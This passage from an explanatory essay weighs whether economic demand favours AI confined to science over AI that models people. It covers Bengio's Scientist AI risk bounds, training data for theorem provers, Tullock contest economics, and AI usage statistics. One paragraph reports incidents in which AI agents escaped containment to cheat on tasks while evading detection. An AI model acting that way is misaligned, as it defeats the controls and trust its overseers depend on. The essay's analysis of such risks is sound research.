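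They expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. Their example is a predictor that screens a chatbot's replies for harm to users' mental health. Suppose that harming 100 users would require the predictor to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of them. If one predictor in 100 makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 mistakes is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

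Bengio and colleagues give this number only for illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume that the mistakes are independent. The share depends heavily on whether they are, and it could be as high as one in 100 if a single flaw, such as a failure to recognize that flattery can be harmful, caused all 10,000 mistakes. Nobody can calculate *C* or *R* directly for a realistic system. Testers could refute a low estimate of *R* by finding many dangerous predictors, but they couldn't confirm it by failing to find any. The paper doesn't provide a finished method for separating facts from claims in the training text, and it leaves most of the experimental tests to future work.

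Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to build the Scientist AI. In July 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia donated computing resources to LawZero, and in September, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars (LawZero, 2026). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* reports that the organization plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Until then, the case for a Scientist AI rests mostly on theory.

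### What current research systems have learned from

Systems that learned from human language are very good at science and mathematics, which partly answers Hubinger's open question about training costs. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes today's most powerful systems as learning first by imitating vast amounts of human-written text and then from rewards for answers that users approve. This is nearly the opposite of Hubinger's plan, and the second step directly rewards winning the sort of approval that worried Kumar and Garrabrant.

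General models trained this way also do open-ended research, as Google's Gemini did in Stellar Colosseum. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) reports that a system of the same name produced a manuscript that passed peer review at a 2025 workshop. The system directs language models through the whole research process, from first idea to finished paper. Passing peer review is weaker evidence of quality when the system that wrote the paper has learned from text how reviewers think, for the same reason that approval was less informative to the transit system's owners.

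Carlsmith noted that strategic understanding is hard to limit in systems trained on internet text, so developers could try training only on scientific papers, which contain little about persuasion or elections. But Bengio and colleagues point out that all the world's scientific publications are a small amount of data compared with what current language models are trained on. They take some hope from the fact that people learn from far less text than machines do, so a better training method might need less.

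Specialized systems show that a machine can be superhuman at a task without learning about people. AlphaFold learned from the sequences and known shapes of proteins, and AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules by playing against itself. But neither does open-ended research. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins but doesn't decide which ones are worth studying or what to try when an experiment fails.

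AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind presented in 2024, comes closer. It proves theorems in school geometry, where the hard step is often to add a point or line that the problem doesn't mention. Its language model learned to suggest these additions from about 100 million computer-generated examples, with no proofs written by people. A second program worked out what followed from them. Together they solved 25 of 30 problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads. Solving these problems takes some of the invention that open-ended work requires, but only within one small branch of mathematics.

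DeepMind went back to using human writing when it built AlphaProof to handle a wider range of mathematics than AlphaGeometry. AlphaProof started from a language model already trained on existing text and code, and it practiced on about a million problems that a version of Gemini had translated into formal language. This doesn't prove that a broad research system needs human text. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training AI in virtual worlds generated by a program, and a developer with enough computing power might get much further that way than AlphaGeometry did.

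It might take fewer resources to let a general model do the research first and then train a second, narrower model on its formal proofs. The second model's training data would include the mathematics but not the novels, sales pitches and political speeches used to train the first. The second model might still pick up traces of human interests from the choice of theorems, but it would have little opportunity to learn how people respond to threats or bribes. It is uncertain whether it could solve problems that the general model could not.

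Developers can also restrict what a general model can do without changing what it knows. For example, keeping Stellar Colosseum's agents off the internet didn't remove what Gemini had learned about people during training. Such restrictions sometimes fail even when an agent doesn't need to break them to complete its task. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) describes recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks while trying to evade detection.

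A laboratory that wants only proofs can choose between a general model that already works and a confined one that it would have to develop. Its owners have little reason to pay for the confined model unless they care a great deal about the difference in risk or someone else requires them to develop it.

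## Whether the most valuable uses of AI are adversarial

The last premise of the reassuring argument is that much of what people will pay for is tasks that need little strategic modeling. But the private value of a use of AI, which is what it is worth to whoever pays for it, can differ greatly from its social value, which is what it is worth to everyone together.

Two neighbors are in court over a strip of land worth $100,000, and an AI wins the case for the one who would otherwise have lost. The AI was worth up to $100,000 to him but nothing to the two of them together, because the land only changed hands. An AI that finds a cheap cure for a common disease may save millions of lives and still earn its owner very little if other firms can copy the cure.

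### A contest for a fixed prize

The economist Gordon Tullock described a simple model of such fights in *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980). Two firms compete for a prize worth *V*, such as a government contract. They spend *x*₁ and *x*₂ on the competition, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ measure how effective each firm's spending is. Firm 1's chance of winning is its share of the total effective effort:

*a*₁*x*₁ / (*a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂)

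Each firm adds to its spending until one more dollar would raise its expected winnings by just a dollar. For firm 1, one more dollar raises them by *Va*₁*a*₂*x*₂ / (*a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂)². For firm 2, the expression is the same with *x*₁ on top in place of *x*₂. Both must equal 1, so the firms spend the same amount even if one is more effective than the other:

*x*₁ = *x*₂ = *Va*₁*a*₂ / (*a*₁ + *a*₂)²

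If two equally effective firms compete for a prize of 100, each spends 25. Each has an even chance of winning, so its expected net gain is 25. Together, the firms spend half the value of the prize competing for it.

Now suppose firm 1 buys an AI that doubles the effectiveness of its spending. The results, before anyone pays for the AI, are:

| Who has the AI | Each firm spends | Firm 1 expects to gain | Firm 2 expects to gain |
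|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Firm 1 only | 22.2 | 44.4 | 11.1 |
| Both | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Firm 1 would pay up to 19.4 to be the only one with the AI. Once firm 1 has it, firm 2 would pay up to 13.9 to catch up. When both have it, each is back where it started, minus the price of the AI. At a price of 12, each firm does better by buying the AI whatever the other does, so both buy it and end up with 13 instead of 25.

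The seller could earn even more by auctioning a single copy. The winner would have 44.4 and the loser 11.1, so each firm would bid up to 33.3. By comparison, an AI that saved each firm 10 in electricity would make them 20 better off together, but neither would pay more than 10 for it.

After the United States banned cigarette advertising on television and radio in 1971, cigarette companies spent less on advertising and their profits rose. Much of the advertising had apparently served only to keep up with competitors.

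The example assumes a large advantage. In El and Zou's experiment, training a model to win over an audience raised its average chance of winning to about 55% at best. An advantage of that size would be worth only about 5 in the example.

It also assumes that nobody outside the contest gains or loses. Suppose the firms are two fruit shops competing for the same customers. If they compete by selling better fruit, and customers gain 1 from each unit of effective effort, customers are 50 better off when both shops have the AI. If they compete with misleading advertisements, and customers lose 1 from each unit, customers are 50 worse off. The shops would pay the same for the AI either way, so you can't tell from its price whether it helps or harms anyone else.

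### What inventors keep

Inventors usually have the opposite problem, because most of the benefit of their work goes to consumers. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that innovators in American business outside farming kept about 2.2% of the gain from technological progress between 1948 and 2001 as extra profit, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*. Innovators capture about 7% at first, but their extra profits shrink over time.

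At that rate, an inventor would pay 19.4 for an AI only if it raised the total value of her inventions by about 880, while the firm in the contest would pay the same for an AI that created almost no value.

However, 2.2% is an average over a whole economy, and a drug company with a strong patent can keep far more. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen's *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013) estimates the return on an additional dollar a company spends on research. One firm's research can help other firms that use similar technology, but it can also take customers from firms that sell similar products. To separate these effects, the economists measured how much firms' patents overlapped and how much their markets did. IBM and Intel, for example, worked on similar technology but mostly sold different products.

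In American data from 1981 to 2001, the benefit from shared knowledge was larger than the loss from business taken from rivals. An additional dollar of research raised the economy's output by about 55 cents a year and the firm's own output by about 21 cents. If a firm keeps 21 of every 55 cents, an AI for inventors has to create only about 51 in value to sell for 19.4. This share is much higher than Nordhaus's estimate, partly because it covers only research by companies and its effect on companies' output. Nordhaus compared profits with the gains from all new technology, including gains that reached buyers as lower prices.

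Even the higher estimate leaves research at a disadvantage against contests, and economists have long worried that talented people respond to such differences. William Baumol argued in *Entrepreneurship: Productive, Unproductive, and Destructive* (1990) that societies differ more in what they reward ambitious people for doing than in how many such people they have. He retells a Roman story in which an inventor showed the emperor Tiberius unbreakable glass. Tiberius asked whether anyone else knew how to make it, and when the inventor said no, had him killed so that gold would not lose its value. In imperial China, ambitious families prepared their sons for the examinations that led to official posts, which could be very lucrative.

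*The Allocation of Talent* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1991) found that economies grew faster where more students chose engineering, and slower where more chose law. This is only a correlation across countries, and fast growth may draw students into engineering. Lawyers also do plenty of useful work, such as writing contracts that let strangers trade safely.

An engineer who becomes a lobbyist is no longer available to design turbines, but a company can run one AI model for both jobs at once. Chips and developers' time are still scarce, though, and a developer with room for one more training project will be tempted to choose the one whose customers pay most. Governments and charities can correct for this by funding research without expecting to keep the benefits, as they already do with human scientists.

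### Persuaders and guards

*One Quarter of GDP Is Persuasion* (McCloskey and Klamer, 1995) estimates how much of the economy consists of changing other people's minds. It guesses the share of each occupation's work that is persuasion and multiplies it by the number of people in the occupation. Antioch's *Revisiting McCloskey and Klamer after a quarter of a century* reproduces the weights, which are 100% for lawyers and public relations specialists, 75% for salespeople, managers and teachers, 50% for nurses and police officers, and 25% for natural scientists. The weighted total was 26% of American employment in 1993. Using the same weights, Antioch got 30% for 2009.

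The result depends heavily on the weights. Halving the 75% weight would reduce the 2009 figure from 30% to about 19%. Most of this persuasion also isn't part of any contest, as when a teacher gets a bored pupil to try fractions or a nurse talks a patient into finishing his antibiotics.

Lawyers, public relations specialists and salespeople make up only about 5% of employment in Antioch's 2009 figures, using the same weights. Even that share includes work that isn't adversarial, such as a shop assistant helping someone find shoes that fit. Antioch adds that some persuasion may be wasted because opponents cancel out one another's efforts, as the firms in Tullock's contest do.

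The estimate leaves out people who serve a conflict without persuading anyone, such as engineers who build missiles. Samuel Bowles and Arjun Jayadev include them in what they call guard labor, the work of enforcing rules and protecting property and power. They estimated that about a quarter of the American labor force did such work in the early 2000s. They counted soldiers, weapons makers, police officers, private guards and workplace supervisors. Their broadest measure also included prisoners and unemployed people, on the theory that the threat of unemployment disciplines workers.

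Critics object most to including supervisors, who are a large part of the total. A supervisor on a building site may spend ten minutes checking that nobody has left early and the rest of the day making sure the concrete arrives before the crane leaves. Counting unemployed people as guards is even harder to justify, since they aren't doing any work. Adding this quarter to the 30% for persuasion would also double-count supervisors and police, because both estimates include them.

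Using spending figures avoids guessing how people divide their working days. The figures below are approximate and cover the United States. The lobbying and campaign figures come from the research group OpenSecrets, the military figure from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the research figure from the National Science Foundation, and the advertising figure from industry estimates.

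| Purpose | Spending | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Federal lobbying | $4.4 billion | 2024 |
| Federal election campaigns | $16 billion | 2023 and 2024 together |
| Advertising | $380 billion | 2024 |
| Research and development | $940 billion | 2023 |
| Military | $1 trillion | 2024 |

Research cost about 75 times as much as lobbying and one year of campaigning together. Adding advertising and the military to lobbying and campaigning brings their total above research, but these categories don't divide neatly into conflict and creation. Some of the military budget pays for research, an army can prevent a war, and an advertisement can tell people about something they want. A drug company's research budget, meanwhile, may go toward a near-copy of a rival's drug.

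Spending on lobbying is surprisingly low given how much is at stake. In Tullock's example, two equal firms together spend half the value of the prize. By that rule, $4.4 billion of lobbying would imply a prize of less than $9 billion, but the federal government spends almost $7 trillion a year. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) argues that most campaign donations are small gifts from people who enjoy taking part in politics, and that they buy little influence over policy.

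Current spending on lobbying doesn't show whether AI would make it much more attractive. If extra money buys little influence because legislators have limited time for meetings, a better AI lobbyist won't be worth much more. But AI could make lobbying much more attractive if the main limit is a shortage of people who know which argument will persuade which legislator.

### What people use AI for

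Companies' records show what people already ask AI to do. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than a billion people use ChatGPT. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) analyzes data on a million requests a month from individual accounts, and only 32.2% of those in September 2026 were related to work.

In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) classified what its model Claude produced in conversations, excluding its coding tool and programs that call the model directly. The last column below is a rough judgment about each category.

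| Use | Share | Is there usually an opponent? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: practical guidance | 28.1% of requests | Rarely |
| ChatGPT: writing | 21.4% | Depends on the reader |
| ChatGPT: images and other media | 8.8% | Rarely |
| ChatGPT: programming, math and data analysis | 4.6% | Not in the core task |
| Claude: explanations | 17% of conversations | Rarely |
| Claude: documents and reports | 15% | Sometimes |
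| Claude: guidance | 11% | Rarely |
| Claude: code and technical work | about a sixth | Not in the core task |

Most of these uses don't look adversarial. People want to know how to fix a tap, what a word means or how to get fit. But broad categories can hide some conflict. "Writing" covers both a thank-you letter and a letter threatening to sue, and someone who asks for guidance may want to know how to get a raise from a reluctant boss.

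The same problem affects the figures on work. Rijo (2026), in *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*, reports that 21.6% of American work requests in early 2026 were about making decisions and solving problems. That category could include both choosing a font for a report and deciding whether to start a price war.

Individual accounts also leave out much of what businesses do with AI. A US Census Bureau survey, described in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18% of American firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Of those firms, 52% used it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development and 41% in information technology, according to TechInformed. Competitive work ranks first by this measure. But each firm counts equally, whether it is a bakery that writes one advertisement a month or a bank with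 thousands of users.

Counting messages gives a different ranking. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied 8.7 million messages from 973 organizations that had bought ChatGPT for their staff. In a given week, more than half of active users used it to write documentation or other technical text, and nearly half used it for technical digital work. Many also used it for sales and marketing, but the largest shares of messages were for technical writing, technical digital work and drafting messages.

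Technical work is even more dominant when companies hand whole tasks to AI agents. Coding and operating computer systems or other agents make up nearly 75% of such messages from businesses, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*. But other departments are catching up. From February 2026, the number of people using OpenAI's coding agent Codex at these businesses grew 108-fold in legal departments, 41-fold in sales and 26-fold in marketing, but only fivefold in engineering. Such growth is easier from a small start, so engineering could still have more users.

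Between November 2025 and February 2026, two uses at least doubled their share of the requests that software sends directly to Claude, according to the March edition of the Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026). One was sales outreach, such as finding likely customers and drafting emails to them. The other was automated trading, including watching markets and proposing investments. In trading, at least, one trader's profit often comes from another's loss.

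These figures count requests or users, which is a poor guide to value. A company might gain more from one good answer about whether to settle a lawsuit than from 10,000 recipes. Wages give a little more information about value. Anthropic matched work conversations to occupations and found that conversations matched to better-paid occupations generally used more tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and their tasks used about 2.5 times as many tokens. But pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, and their tasks used only about a twentieth as many tokens.

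Another way to find the most valuable uses is to ask companies that buy AI. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), researchers interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude, who said the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces around AI. This work is neither clearly competitive nor clearly cooperative. A manager who reorganizes a department has to understand what her staff can do and what they will put up with, but she isn't trying to beat them.

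### Code written for a competing firm

A delivery company asks an AI to fix the program that plans its vans' routes. Neither the bug nor the streets adapt to what the AI does, but the company wants shorter routes partly so that it can undercut a rival. Whether the request counts as adversarial depends on whether it is classified by the task itself or by the company's purpose.

Whether most AI use counts as adversarial can depend on the definition. At most about a quarter of the messages that businesses send to agents are adversarial if coding and system operations are excluded, but nearly all are if the term covers any work done for a firm with competitors. The definition matters less for individual ChatGPT accounts. Programming, math and data analysis together make up only 4.6% of their requests, and even counting every work request as adversarial would bring the share to about a third,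 plus any requests about conflicts in people's private lives.

We can judge how adversarial a use of AI is by asking how much of its value would remain if the firm's rivals disappeared. Counting everything a competing firm does would be too broad, since it would include a payroll program, which would be worth just as much without rivals. A routing program would still save fuel, though the company might pass less of the saving on to customers. An advertisement meant to stop customers from switching to a rival would lose nearly all its value.

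Some engineering work would fail this test too. Around 2010, the company Spread Networks spent about $300 million on a new cable between Chicago and New York, which cut a signal's round-trip time from 16 milliseconds to 13. Budish, Cramton and Shim use this example in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). A trader three milliseconds ahead of everyone else can profit from price changes before the others react, but hardly anyone gains if everyone is three milliseconds faster. Digging the straightest possible trench through Pennsylvania was an engineering problem with no opponent, but most of its value came from helping some traders beat others.

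A cooperative task can require a lot of strategic modeling. For example, a divorcing couple might ask an AI to help them agree on who looks after the children on which days. The AI has to predict how each parent will react to a proposal and notice what one of them is reluctant to say. It isn't on either parent's side, and both may be better off for its help.

What an AI has to know about people therefore depends on the work it does, and the buyer's motives don't reliably indicate this. A firm in fierce competition may get its advantage from a better battery, and a confined system could serve it well. The AI in Tullock's contest might be such a system, since the model doesn't specify how the firm becomes twice as effective. But a firm whose competitors have equally good engineering AI will look for another advantage, and an obvious one is a better understanding of its customers and competitors.

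### Where the largest gains might come from

Many people in AI expect the greatest benefits to come from science and engineering. This expectation is part of Hubinger's case for STEM AI, and leaders of AI companies have said similar things. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) notes that research in biology, neuroscience and economics accounts for three of the five benefits that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, describes in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. It also describes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as optimistic about research.

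Epoch AI disagrees with them about the economics. Its researchers calculate that research and development has contributed only about a fifth of the growth in American labor productivity in recent decades. They also argue that research is harder to automate than it looks, because most of a researcher's tasks require more than reasoning. A researcher has to carry out long projects, use several kinds of information and remember what happened months ago. An AI that could do all this could also do most other jobs, which together are worth much more than research.

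A rough calculation supports the last point. American employers spend about $15 trillion a year on wages and benefits. An AI that did a tenth of that work would replace $1.5 trillion of labor, well over the $940 billion that the country spends on research.

The historical argument is weaker, because much of the growth that economists credit to investment depends on earlier research. When an accounting firm replaces its typewriters with computers, the purchase counts as investment, but somebody first had to invent the computer. Research may also contribute more in future if AI makes it much cheaper. The mathematics of 2026 gives some support to both sides. AI proved theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades, even though it could not yet do every part of a researcher's job. But people still had to choose many of the problems and decide whether to trust the results.

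Part of the disagreement disappears once private value is distinguished from social value. Epoch AI is writing about economic output, which counts a cure at roughly the price people pay for it. If a million patients would each have paid $50,000 for a drug that costs them $50, sales come to $50 million, but the drug is worth $50 billion to them. So AI could earn the most money where Epoch AI expects and still do the most good where the optimists expect.

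The third premise of the reassuring argument is about what people will pay for, so the optimists must be right about that as well. If they are wrong, the argument depends on a funder such as a government or a charity being willing to pay for benefits that go to everyone.

Even if Epoch AI is right, most of the demand doesn't have to be for adversarial work. Bookkeeping, warehouse work and processing insurance forms rarely require outwitting an opponent. But many ordinary jobs involve calming an angry caller, training a new colleague or noticing that a customer has misunderstood the contract, none of which a confined theorem-prover could do. An employer who wants a single system for accounts, telephones and sales will need one that knows a great deal about people, even if only the sales work is adversarial.
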